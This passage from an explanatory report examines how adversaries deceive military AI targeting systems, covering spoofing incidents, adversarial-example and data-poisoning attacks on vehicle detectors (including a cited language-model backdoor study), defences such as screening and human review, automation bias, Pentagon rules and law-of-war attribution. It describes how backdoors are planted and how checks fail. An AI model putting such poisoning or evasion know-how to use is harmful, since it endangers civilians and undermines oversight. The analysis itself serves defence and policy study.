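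Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average number of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average. Even that increase might not mean much, because the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, a difference that chance alone could produce.

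In 2017, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That same year, his administration let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without AI. Shabibi's analysis can't separate their effects from Maven's because it has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign under the new rules but without Maven.

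The public also doesn't know which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. The article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Manson's book reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

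The analysis does give reason to doubt that Maven made strikes safer. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Shabibi found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The totals, like the NSA's error rates, would hardly change if an enemy had tricked Maven into causing a few of the 79 deaths.

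### The Russian plane that Syria shot down

On 17 September 2018 Israeli F-16s attacked a site near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syrian forces fired back with an S-200, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, and hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance plane returning to a nearby base. All 15 people on board died.

Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel, saying that the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover and exposed it to Syrian fire, because it reflected radar much more strongly than an F-16. The ministry also said that Israel had given Russia only about a minute's warning and had misled it about where the attack would take place.

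Israel expressed regret for the deaths but held Syria responsible, along with Iran and Hezbollah, whose weapons supplies it said it had been attacking. The Israeli military said that its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when Syria launched the missile, and that the Il-20 had not been in the area during the strike. It also said that the Syrians had fired without making sure that no Russian planes were in the air.

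President Putin at first attributed the loss to a chain of tragic accidental circumstances. Russia then sent Syria newer missiles and control equipment to help Syrian crews recognise Russian aircraft, which suggests Moscow also saw a weakness on the Syrian side. No independent inquiry with access to both countries' radar records has settled the dispute.

If Russia's account is right, the Israeli pilots deceived the air defense by where they flew, not by sending a false signal. The S-200 homed in on a real aircraft's radar reflection. If Israel's account is right, nobody deceived the air defense, and the case is much like the Patriot shootdowns.

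### Warships that were somewhere else

The clearest evidence of deliberate deception comes from cases where nobody fired a weapon. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio so that others can avoid them, and websites use these messages to map shipping. In June 2021 such maps showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* sailing from Odesa, in Ukraine, to within about two nautical miles of Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Webcams showed that both ships were still in Odesa.

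Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, then searched older data for similar tracks. He found false positions going back to 2020 for nearly 100 warships from more than a dozen countries. Satellite images helped him show that some of the ships had been elsewhere. The false messages appeared in data from shore stations but not in data from satellites, which suggested that someone had added them to the data feeds rather than broadcasting them by radio at sea. Nobody has publicly proved who did it.

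Less than a week after the false track appeared, the real *Defender* sailed past Crimea, and Russia said that it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Britain denied that anyone had fired at the ship. If the false track had appeared during that confrontation, it could have supported a claim that the *Defender* was heading for Sevastopol. But a navy has radar and lookouts, and there is no sign that anyone prepared to fire because of the false positions. The incident shows that someone can place convincing false warships in a public data source, which matters most if a targeting system uses that source without checking it against another.

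### Drones pushed off course

In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam and spoof satellite navigation to stop drones from reaching their targets. Drones that lose their way sometimes come down in countries that are not fighting.

In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in southern Estonia. Estonian officials said it was probably a Ukrainian drone meant for a target in Russia, and that Russian jamming or spoofing had diverted it. They blamed Russia rather than Ukraine, which had apparently launched the drone.

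Two weeks later, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland in one night. A Belarusian general said some had lost their way because of electronic warfare, and Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. The Polish government said the incursion was deliberate. Polish journalists later reported that an allied fighter had fired a missile at one of the drones, and that the missile had gone astray and damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said Russia was fully responsible for the damage because it had sent the drones.

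Estonia blamed the side that had diverted the drone, while Poland blamed the side that had launched the drones, even though Belarus said interference had affected some of them. In both cases that side was Russia, so the statements may reflect alliances more than any general view of who is responsible when a weapon goes astray.

The deadliest recent case involving electronic interference was on 25 December 2024, when Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger plane near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. The pilots had reported losing satellite navigation, and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, blamed both Russian electronic warfare and fire from the ground. In October 2025 Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the plane, and said the air-defence crew had been responding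 to Ukrainian drones. He also mentioned technical failures. The interference may have added to the confusion, but there is no public evidence that anyone used it to make the airliner look like a drone.

### Could someone have caused these deaths on purpose?

A deceiver would find some of these accidents much easier to reproduce than others. The loss of Iran Air 655 depended on a gun battle, a warning about fighters, a misread code and perhaps a reused number, all within minutes. A deceiver could imitate a military transponder code but could hardly arrange the rest. Minab required only one wrong database entry that nobody corrected. A deceiver who got such an entry accepted could wait years for the deployer to act on it, but could not choose when.

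| Case | What it shows about deliberate deception | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | A crew can fire on the strength of one wrong identification, even when their own system holds the correct data | That a deceiver could have produced the same chain of errors |
| Patriot shootdowns | An automatic system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and leave people about a minute to object | How a learned classifier would respond to false signals |
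| Minab | A false label can survive for years and pass through a modern targeting process | That anyone planted the label, or that AI misidentified the school |
| Somalia | Casualty totals would not reveal a few deaths caused by deception | Whether Maven increased deaths, or whether anyone deceived it |
| Il-20 | One party's movements may expose another to a third party's missile | Whether Israel intended this, since the two accounts conflict |
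| False warships | Someone could invent believable military positions on a large scale | That a weapon would fire because of them |
| Diverted drones | Interference can send a real weapon into a country outside the war | That the deceiver could choose whom it hit |

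## What stops false data before a strike, and where do the defences fail?

Accurate information about both Iran Air 655 and the school in Minab existed before the missiles hit, but the people making the decisions either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. Defences against deliberate deception can fail in the same way. A deceiver can also study those defences and pick a trick they don't cover.

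### Checking who sent a message

Authentication usually relies on a secret number called a key. The sender's equipment uses the key and the message to calculate a short code, then sends the code with the message. The receiver uses its own key to check that the code fits the message. If someone has changed the message, the check fails, and an attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code for a new one. The attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again, so messages normally include the time or a serial number.

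Authentication works well against some of the tricks described so far. It would keep an intruder without the key out of a drone swarm. The false warships could appear on shipping maps partly because ships' position broadcasts carry no authentication code. Satellite navigation is improving, and Europe's Galileo satellites began offering authentication of their civilian signals in 2025.

But a valid code proves only that the sender had the key. Someone who captures a drone with its key inside can send false reports that pass every check. Every SIM card also uses a secret key to prove its identity to the phone network. The cards that Taliban leaders shuffled among themselves would still have passed this check.

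Authentication cannot help when a camera misidentifies an object such as the toy turtle, because the object sends no code to check. It also protects soldiers much better than bystanders. Military aircraft can carry transponders that answer a challenge with a code only their own side can produce. A valid answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer does not reliably mean that it is hostile, since a transponder can fail, as the British Tornado's apparently did. Civilians have no such codes, so a system that treats everyone who cannot authenticate themselves as suspect will treat every civilian that way.

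### Training on deceptive examples

Developers can make a classifier harder to fool through adversarial training. They alter pictures to cause errors, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat this as the classifier changes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits so that one network misclassified 89% of them. They then trained a similar network this way, and it misclassified 18% of such images.

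The gain may not carry over to a different attack. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained classifiers to sort small photographs into ten categories, such as lorries, ships and frogs, then tested them against two attacks. The first changed every pixel in a single step, as Goodfellow and colleagues had done. The second made a series of smaller changes, recalculating the best direction after each one. Both could change a pixel's brightness by at most eight steps on a 255-step scale. The table gives the share of photographs that each classifier labelled correctly.

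| How the classifier was trained | Ordinary photographs | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ordinary photographs | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On the many-step attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second classifier misclassified every photograph altered by the many-step attack. It did better on photographs altered by the one-step attack than on ordinary ones, probably because it had learned to recognise traces of that attack. A developer who tested it only against the one-step attack would have thought the problem was solved.

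Training on the stronger attack gave some protection against both. By 2024, other researchers had used much larger training runs to raise the last figure in the table to about 74%. That figure still applies only to very faint changes, whereas someone who prints a deceptive pattern on a toy can change its appearance as much as they like.

The third classifier made mistakes on 12.7% of ordinary photographs, compared with 4.8% for the first. On most days nobody is trying to deceive a sentry gun, so a defence that more than doubled its everyday errors could kill more villagers than it saved. To judge whether the defence would do more good than harm, developers would have to know how often to expect deception, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

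### Screening the training data

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested how much poisoned pictures could harm software that recognises military vehicles, and whether a program could find those pictures beforehand. Large public collections of military pictures are scarce, so they built a small one from online sources. It had 1,456 pictures of 2,438 vehicles, each a civilian car, a military truck or a tank.

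To poison the collection, they pasted a small colourful square into some of the pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". They trained two widely used object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on the altered collection. Then they added the square to new pictures and counted how often the detectors wrongly reported a military truck. Mistaking a civilian car for a military truck could get its driver killed, though the count also includes tanks mistaken for trucks.

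The researchers tried nine sizes of square. These are the attack's best results at each level of poisoning:

| Training pictures poisoned | Success rate, YOLOv3 | Success rate, YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not tested | 10.0% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 39.4% |
| 40% | 52.2% | 49.5% |

This backdoor was clumsy because the detector that the square fooled 52.2% of the time had also become much worse at recognising vehicles in clean pictures, and its score on a standard measure of accuracy fell from 94.2 to 71.5 out of 100. The poisoned detectors often reported military trucks in pictures without the square, sometimes as often as in pictures with it. They seem to have learned at least as much from the wrong labels as from the square. A developer with a clean set of test pictures would have noticed the problem, and few attackers could tamper with a third of a collection.

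Attackers may need far less poisoned data to compromise other kinds of model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes, although the backdoor only made them produce gibberish.

The screening program, also called AutoDetect, uses a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds familiar things well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect finds the small area of each picture with the largest error and flags the picture if that error is unusually large for a clean one. It works without access to the detector or a set of military pictures already known to be clean.

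Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect on pairs of pictures, one clean and one poisoned with a square covering about 0.6% of the image. Their measure equals the chance that the program rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. AutoDetect scored 94.1% on military vehicles and 96.5% and 97.0% on two collections of everyday photographs. An existing method, PAD, scored 90.2% on the military vehicles but only 63.3% and 72.5% on the everyday collections.

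A program that scores 94.1% in the test could still flag mostly clean pictures in a real collection, because half of the test pictures were poisoned and the real share might be tiny. Suppose a developer sets the program to catch 85% of poisoned pictures and it wrongly flags 15% of clean ones, which is roughly what such a score would allow. In a collection of 100,000 pictures with 100 poisoned, it would flag 85 poisoned pictures and almost 15,000 clean ones. This is the base-rate problem again, but it does much less harm here, because the developer can throw away every flagged picture without hurting anybody. The greater worry is the 15 poisoned pictures that the program would miss.

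AutoDetect also examines only the picture, not the label, so it should miss ordinary photographs of farmers with hoes that someone has labelled "armed". A plain yellow triangle might also be so easy to rebuild that it doesn't stand out. The researchers used a colourful pattern in their main tests, and they note that some earlier defences have difficulty with natural-looking or unfamiliar patches.

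### Comparing two sources

Suppose a camera and a radar each mistake a harmless vehicle for a threat 1% of the time, and a weapon fires only when both report a threat. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same vehicle this often:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Out of a million harmless vehicles, either sensor alone would wrongly flag 10,000. Together they would flag 100.

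Now suppose a deceiver shows both sensors the same false threat for one in every thousand harmless vehicles. All 1,000 of those vehicles pass the check, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to about 1,100, and roughly nine in ten are now deliberately caused. Khan and Hasan's phantom cars and pedestrians appeared in camera and LiDAR data at once, which suggests that detection software would accept matching false signals.

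The gain also disappears, even if nobody is deceiving the system, when both sources depend on the same information. A camera and a radar may both use one satellite receiver to find their position. If the receiver is wrong, both will indicate the same wrong street, so the pair will be wrong as often as the receiver is. Drone operators had the same problem when both required intelligence sources came from the NSA's phone data. Two matching reports are also more convincing than one, so people may check less carefully for a shared error.

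Requiring two sensors to agree makes the weapon miss more real threats. If each sensor detects 95% of real threats, the two agree on only about 90% of them, and an enemy who wants to hide needs to blind only one. A commander who is losing soldiers this way might let the weapon fire when either sensor reports a threat. The chance of wrongly flagging a harmless vehicle would then be 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, almost 200 times higher than when both sensors must agree. In principle, an enemy could hide often enough to make the deployer relax the rule, then create false threats.

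The most useful second source is one the deceiver cannot easily tamper with. Webcam footage from Odesa showed that the warship tracks were false, and Kaspersky's researchers began to doubt the clue pointing to North Korea partly because of what they had learned at a hotel in Pyeongchang. Neither check was automated, and both took time.

### Can a person act as a fail-safe?

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human operator can be this second source. Software has mistaken a slightly altered picture of a school bus for an ostrich, but a person would still see a bus. People also make mistakes, but they are not fooled by the same patterns, so their errors should be close to independent of the software's. The argument would hold even if autonomous weapons one day made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, because their remaining mistakes could include disasters that any person would have prevented.

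I think of Alpha's sentry guns as the best case for this view.

A supervisor watching the video would have seen villagers carrying toys home from market and could have stopped the guns after the first shot, if not before. But a supervisor whose screen shows only a map symbol marked "rifle" has nothing but the software's label to go on, so approving it is not an independent check.

Many of the other deceptions, such as a toy rifle, would fool people too. Nobody can tell by intuition whether 80 features of a phone's use belong to a courier or to a journalist who interviews militants, and a planted phone looks the same to an analyst as to a program.

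Amoroso and colleagues hold that, besides a label, the operator needs understandable information about the data the machine is using and why it recommends what it does. They admit that engineers are far from providing this for deep networks, and that a deceiver can also attack the explanation. In one experiment they describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but its explanation now pointed only to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An operator who saw that might reject a correct label, and someone could presumably use the same method to give a false label a plausible explanation.

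### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it, can stop even a reviewer who has the evidence from using it. People may miss something because the machine did not mention it, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half of the students also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The researchers told these students the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the gauges were always right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges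 contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

These were students with nothing at stake, but related work with professional pilots found the same tendency. A 2024 experiment came closer to targeting. Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, and his colleagues briefly showed people a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one from memory and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their choice in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had reason to be unsure after seeing the images so briefly, and a reviewer watching blurred drone video may be similarly unsure.

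A deployer could reduce this bias by asking reviewers to describe what they see before showing them the software's label. It could also add known false targets to their work and count how many they catch, as airports do by inserting pictures of weapons into baggage scans. Both methods take time, and commanders often buy the software to save time.

### Seconds to decide

Witnesses raised this conflict on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), they argued that AI can shape the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the final decision. "Authenticate" here means establishing that the AI's recommendation is right, which is broader than checking a code.

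Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She doubted that someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI had cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that this speed makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgment before a strike.

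One person checking 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran, working 24 hours without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the list and working the same hours would have had almost half an hour per target. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked the list, or for how long. But the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team suggest that the time AI saved went to striking more targets rather than checking them more carefully.

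Just Security notes that faster analysis could also reduce civilian harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) instead calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system. A moratorium would remove the turtle problem, but the human planners in Minab would still have had the outdated record they relied on.

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that lawmakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions. He said small changes in the input can produce very different outputs, and it may be hard to reconstruct why.

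Good records would not save the first victims of a deception, but they could help the deployer discover it before it worked again. Amoroso and colleagues support a proposal for weapons that automatically record and securely store evidence of what their operators did in each engagement. Such records are needed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when journalists and others pressed the Pentagon about AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether its forces had used AI.

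### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, contains the main American rules on deception of autonomous weapons. The White House ordered a revision, but the Pentagon had announced no replacement by the start of December 2026.

The directive aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. It does not demand that such failures never happen. Its main requirements on deception are these:

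- Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adaptive enemies who use realistic countermeasures.
- Weapons that use AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing".
- Hardware and software must have suitable protection against tampering, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources.
- A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must break it off or ask an operator.
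- The armed services must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. They need new approval if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from enemies change so much that the earlier approval no longer applies.

Under these rules, Alpha's guns would have needed senior approval because they fired at people. The requirement to break off an attack would not have helped the villagers, since the guns were inside their permitted area and nothing indicated a problem. The other requirements would have helped only if a tester had thought of printed toys. The directive sets no numbers for "sufficient confidence", so two honest officials could disagree about whether a weapon had passed.

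It also exempts some weapons from senior approval, including supervised systems that strike objects such as missiles to defend a base or ship from sudden attack. Amoroso and colleagues describe such purely defensive systems as uncontroversial because they react faster than people can and protect lives. But a Patriot battery would probably qualify for the exemption, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

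The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not govern an automatic counterattack like MonsterMind. Nor does it cover systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out much of the software that recommends targets to planners. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says the Pentagon used many such systems to plan strikes on Iran and that Congress now wants rules for them too. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write the directive into law, so a defence secretary could not undo its rules by rewriting it.

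### What is public about testing

If testers walk 1,000 villagers past a sentry gun and it never mistakes one for a soldier, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.3%, but only for people like those in the test. A deceiver looks for an object that the testers did not try, and the gun might fail on that object almost every time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says more generally that nobody can reliably predict how such software will behave in conditions unlike those it was trained in.

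Testers therefore need people whose job is to fool the weapon. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called GARD to develop defences against attempts to deceive machine learning systems. GARD also produced public tools for testing those defences. In 2025 DARPA began another programme, SABER, to build a team that would attack military AI systems under realistic conditions and measure how well they withstood the attacks.

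The Pentagon has published the aims of these programmes, but no results showing how often a fielded targeting system labels a harmless person a threat when someone is trying to cause that mistake. It has a good reason for secrecy, since a list of successful tricks would help an enemy, but it may also not know the error rate. Kuntz (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence And War* that the department lacked the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms would be. Under the directive, the Pentagon's independent testing office evaluates whether the major autonomous weapons it oversees have passed realistic tests, including tests of what an enemy might do to them. In May 2025, a month before Kuntz's warning, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that office to cut its staff by about half.

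## In the law of war, who is the attacker when a weapon has been deceived?

Alpha's guns killed the villagers, but they fired because Beta had handed out the turtles. Before asking who broke the law, lawyers have to decide which army was the attacker, because the strictest rules protecting civilians from a strike apply only to the attacker.

### What an attacker has to do

An attacker must verify its targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take feasible steps to reduce it. According to the ICRC, lawful targets include civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and most of these rules also apply in civil wars.

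A party that isn't attacking has weaker duties. It must take constant care to spare civilians, direct its operations only at military objectives, and protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of fighting. But Kwik points out that it does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. He thinks these weaker duties would still forbid a trick that would obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street. They offer less protection when the danger is smaller or less certain.

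Suppose Beta wants Alpha's guns to waste ammunition on imaginary soldiers, and expects stray shots to kill two villagers. If Beta is the attacker, it must ask whether the military gain justifies two deaths, and whether it could wait until the street is empty. If only Alpha is the attacker, only Alpha has to weigh the harm, and it doesn't know that the soldiers are imaginary.

### Why it is usually whoever fires

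As Kwik explains, a lawful ruse doesn't normally change who the attacker is. If a smokescreen makes a laser-guided bomb miss a bunker and hit a house, the army that dropped the bomb is still the attacker. It has to expect tricks like this and plan for them.

Kwik borrows an example from Paul Scharre, in which a tank crew hears a radio message ordering it to fire on its own side. If the crew obeyed and also killed people at a market, we would blame the crew's stupidity, not the enemy's failure to take precautions. Kwik doubts that we would react the same way if a pair of patterned sunglasses had fooled the tank's software. A crew can recognise a suspicious order, but nobody can tell by looking at sunglasses how a classifier will respond to them.

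Deceiving a weapon with a toy or a pair of sunglasses could count as an attack, even though neither object is violent. Computer code isn't violent either, and lawyers increasingly judge cyber operations by their effects. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* gives the example of disabling a military air traffic control system, which counts as an attack if it will foreseeably kill people. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27* includes a cyber operation that kills intensive care patients by cutting off a hospital's electricity.

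*Scenario 27* describes a state that fires a missile at a building, learns that civilians live there, and steers the missile into an empty car park. CCDCOE considers this a new attack because the state knowingly sent a weapon at a new place, even though it did so to save lives. Other lawyers would call it a cancellation or a continuation of the original attack. If CCDCOE is right, a deceiver can be an attacker despite having a good motive.

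### When a hacker takes the controls

The clearest exception to the usual answer is a takeover. The *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020) holds that anyone who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to how much control they have and for how long. If they act for a state, that state is responsible too. The Manual records what a group of international experts could agree on, but it isn't legally binding.

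CCDCOE considers a case in which State A fires a missile at a military target in State B. State B expects the strike to kill civilians as well, so it hacks the missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in State A. CCDCOE concludes that State B has carried out an illegal attack, even though it was trying to protect its own people. Tsvetelina van Benthem, a legal scholar, also concludes in *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) that sending a missile back at the enemy is an attack. A state must take feasible measures to protect its own civilians, but CCDCOE argues that a measure isn't feasible if it breaks another rule.

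If a missile crashes while both sides are fighting for control of it, the Oslo Manual says it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either side. CCDCOE thinks the circumstances will often make attribution possible. If a state could predict that its hacking would endanger its own population, it bears at least some responsibility for what happened.

### Three kinds of partial control

Beta never controlled Alpha's guns. The Oslo Manual comes closest to this case when it discusses a hacker who interferes with a weapon without fully taking it over. It describes three situations:

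- The hacker knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of targets, that the hacker has chosen. The hacker is responsible for the consequences.
- The hacker intends the weapon to hit civilians or other protected people, or to strike indiscriminately, which means without distinguishing them from military targets. The hacker is again responsible.
- The hacker foreseeably causes the enemy's attacks to become indiscriminate. The Manual says only that this is likely to conflict with the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians under one's own control.

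Kwik concludes that when indiscriminate fire is foreseeable but not what the hacker wanted, the Manual leaves the attacker's duties with the deployer. He argues that if the experts had considered this hacker an attacker, they would have cited the treaty articles on attacks. Two hackers could therefore do the same thing and cause the same deaths, but only the one who wanted indiscriminate fire would be an attacker.

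The Manual's wording is less clear than this. Its passage on foreseeable harm refers back to "the circumstances described" in the passage on intended harm, so it could be read as adding further breaches by a hacker who already intended the harm, rather than as a milder rule for one who didn't. On that reading, the Manual contains nothing specific about a hacker who foresees indiscriminate fire without wanting it.

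The Manual also does not define "cyber hacking", and few people would use the term for giving away toys. Kwik applies the Manual's reasoning to turtles and poisoned data because they also interfere with a weapon without taking it over.

### Boothby's parry

Boothby calls it a parry when a defender redirects violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. As Kwik explains, Boothby thinks this defender does not take on an attacker's duties, because the defender isn't using the munition as their own weapon. An army that spoofs a missile's navigation so that it misses a barracks has parried the missile, wherever it lands. Britain's false reports to Germany in the Second World War might also count as a parry.

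The idea is persuasive when a missile is already in the air, because the people in the barracks have seconds to act and it would be harsh to make them calculate civilian harm before deflecting the missile. It is less persuasive when a deceiver has weeks to design a pattern and knows that the guns stand beside a market. That deceiver has time to think about where the shots will go and can choose another trick.

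The turtles were not a parry, because Beta wanted the guns to shoot villagers.

### Kwik's five strategies

Kwik starts with what the deceiver is trying to achieve and describes the deceiver's attitude to the resulting harm in terms from criminal law. People cause harm purposely if they want it, knowingly if they are virtually certain it will happen, and recklessly if they strongly suspect it will and go ahead anyway. He distinguishes five strategies:

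| What the deceiver wants | Attitude to harming the deployer's forces | Attitude to harming civilians | Is it an attack by the deceiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military false positive: the system fires at the deployer's own forces | Purposely | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Yes |
| Civilian false positive: the system fires at civilians | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Purposely | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive: the system fires at anything except the deceiver's forces | Knowingly, recklessly or none | Knowingly, recklessly or none | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
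| False negative: the system overlooks the deceiver's forces | None | None | Usually no |
| Random drop: the system makes more errors of any kind | Recklessly or none | Recklessly or none | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

If Beta tricks Alpha's guns into firing at Alpha's tanks, Beta is attacking a lawful target. But it must first check that the guns will hit tanks, and weigh the danger to anyone nearby. It might have to wait until few civilians are around.

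Beta couldn't make the turtles lawful by taking such care, because the law forbids making civilians the target at all. This holds even if Beta also expected to damage Alpha's equipment. In Kwik's example, a pattern painted on a roof makes a drone crash into a block of flats. Beta may destroy the drone, but not the flats.

An agnostic deceiver makes a weapon detect imaginary tanks so that it wastes its shots, without caring whether they hit trees, barrels or a bus. The deceiver may not even know which is most likely. Kwik calls the deceiver's state of mind a "red herring", because foreseeable injury or damage is enough to make the trick an attack. The same imaginary tanks might endanger nobody in an open field but many people in a city.

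Causing a false negative normally isn't an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Some lawyers think an act that seriously harms an enemy's military capacity is enough to be an attack, and on that view using a very effective camouflage patch could count as one. Kwik thinks this would make little practical difference, because hiding soldiers adds little risk for civilians and the deceiver could easily take the required precautions. But that applies only to hiding soldiers. If a deceiver hid civilians from a drone so that it bombed the building next to them, their deaths would be foreseeable, and by Kwik's reasoning the deceiver should count as an attacker.

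Random drop is the hardest to classify because a deceiver who lowers a system's accuracy often doesn't know when or where the deployer will use it. But if the system protects convoys by firing at people who seem about to ambush them, and the trick works only in towns, the deceiver can expect it to shoot civilians, though not know that it will. In his Lieber Institute article, Kwik admits that his framework may not fit false messages inside a swarm, because neither side may be able to foresee anything useful.

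### Where Kwik goes further than the Manual

On Kwik's reading of the Oslo Manual, a deceiver who merely foresees indiscriminate fire isn't an attacker, but he thinks the deceiver should count as one. Even the most reasonable deployer often can't detect an adversarial input before it takes effect, and so can't weigh or prevent the harm. The deceiver knows about the trick and can at least consider who is likely to be nearby.

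This seems right for tricks like the turtle, where only one side knows that civilians are in danger. It is less convincing for a crude decoy that any competent deployer would expect. Kwik doesn't make the deceiver's duties depend on how well hidden the trick was, so his view may favor some deployers more than his argument justifies.

In his view, the deployer must still keep checking that its weapons are reliable and step in if they start to endanger civilians, but it is responsible only for deceptions it could foresee and identify. CCDCOE suggests that a state's feasible precautions could include securing a missile against hackers, but acknowledges that states have not yet explicitly accepted such a duty.

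The Oslo Manual also covers autonomous weapons like Alpha's. It allows that such a weapon might not need humanlike judgment if the deployer uses it only where and when everyone present is certainly a lawful target. A village on market day does not meet that condition. The Manual warns that if lawful use depends on a supervisor, giving that person too many systems to watch puts compliance at risk.

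### Could there be two attackers?

Kwik often writes of responsibility shifting or transferring to the deceiver, as if there could be only one attacker at a time. CCDCOE instead judges each side's conduct separately. In its example, an army fires a missile at a civilian neighbourhood because flawed intelligence led it to think it was aiming at a military target, and the launch still counts as an attack. On this view, it was also an attack when Alpha's guns fired at people they had labelled as riflemen.

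Civilians would be safer if the law treated both armies as attackers. Neither could then avoid its duties by blaming the other, which is the danger that worried Kwik. Treating both as attackers also fits his argument that one side's breach never cancels the other's obligations. Calling Alpha an attacker wouldn't prove that it broke the law, since it may have taken every feasible precaution.

CCDCOE's reading leaves a different gap, because the treaty defines an attack as violence "against the adversary". In *Scenario 27*, State B hacks a missile already heading for one of its own neighbourhoods and moves the point of impact slightly within that neighbourhood, so that it can accuse State A of a war crime. CCDCOE doesn't consider this an attack, because State B directed the missile at something under its own control, but does consider it a clear violation of the victims' right to life under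 human rights law.

Whether giving out the turtles is an attack depends on who controls the place, not on the victims' nationality. Alpha was occupying the town, so giving them out there would be an attack even if the villagers were Beta's own citizens. CCDCOE's reasoning suggests that it would not be an attack if Beta had given them out in a town it held, for Alpha's drones to see. Kwik's table doesn't draw this distinction. The distinction is hard to defend, because the villagers would die in both cases and Beta would have wanted them dead for the same reason.

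### Falsified phone records

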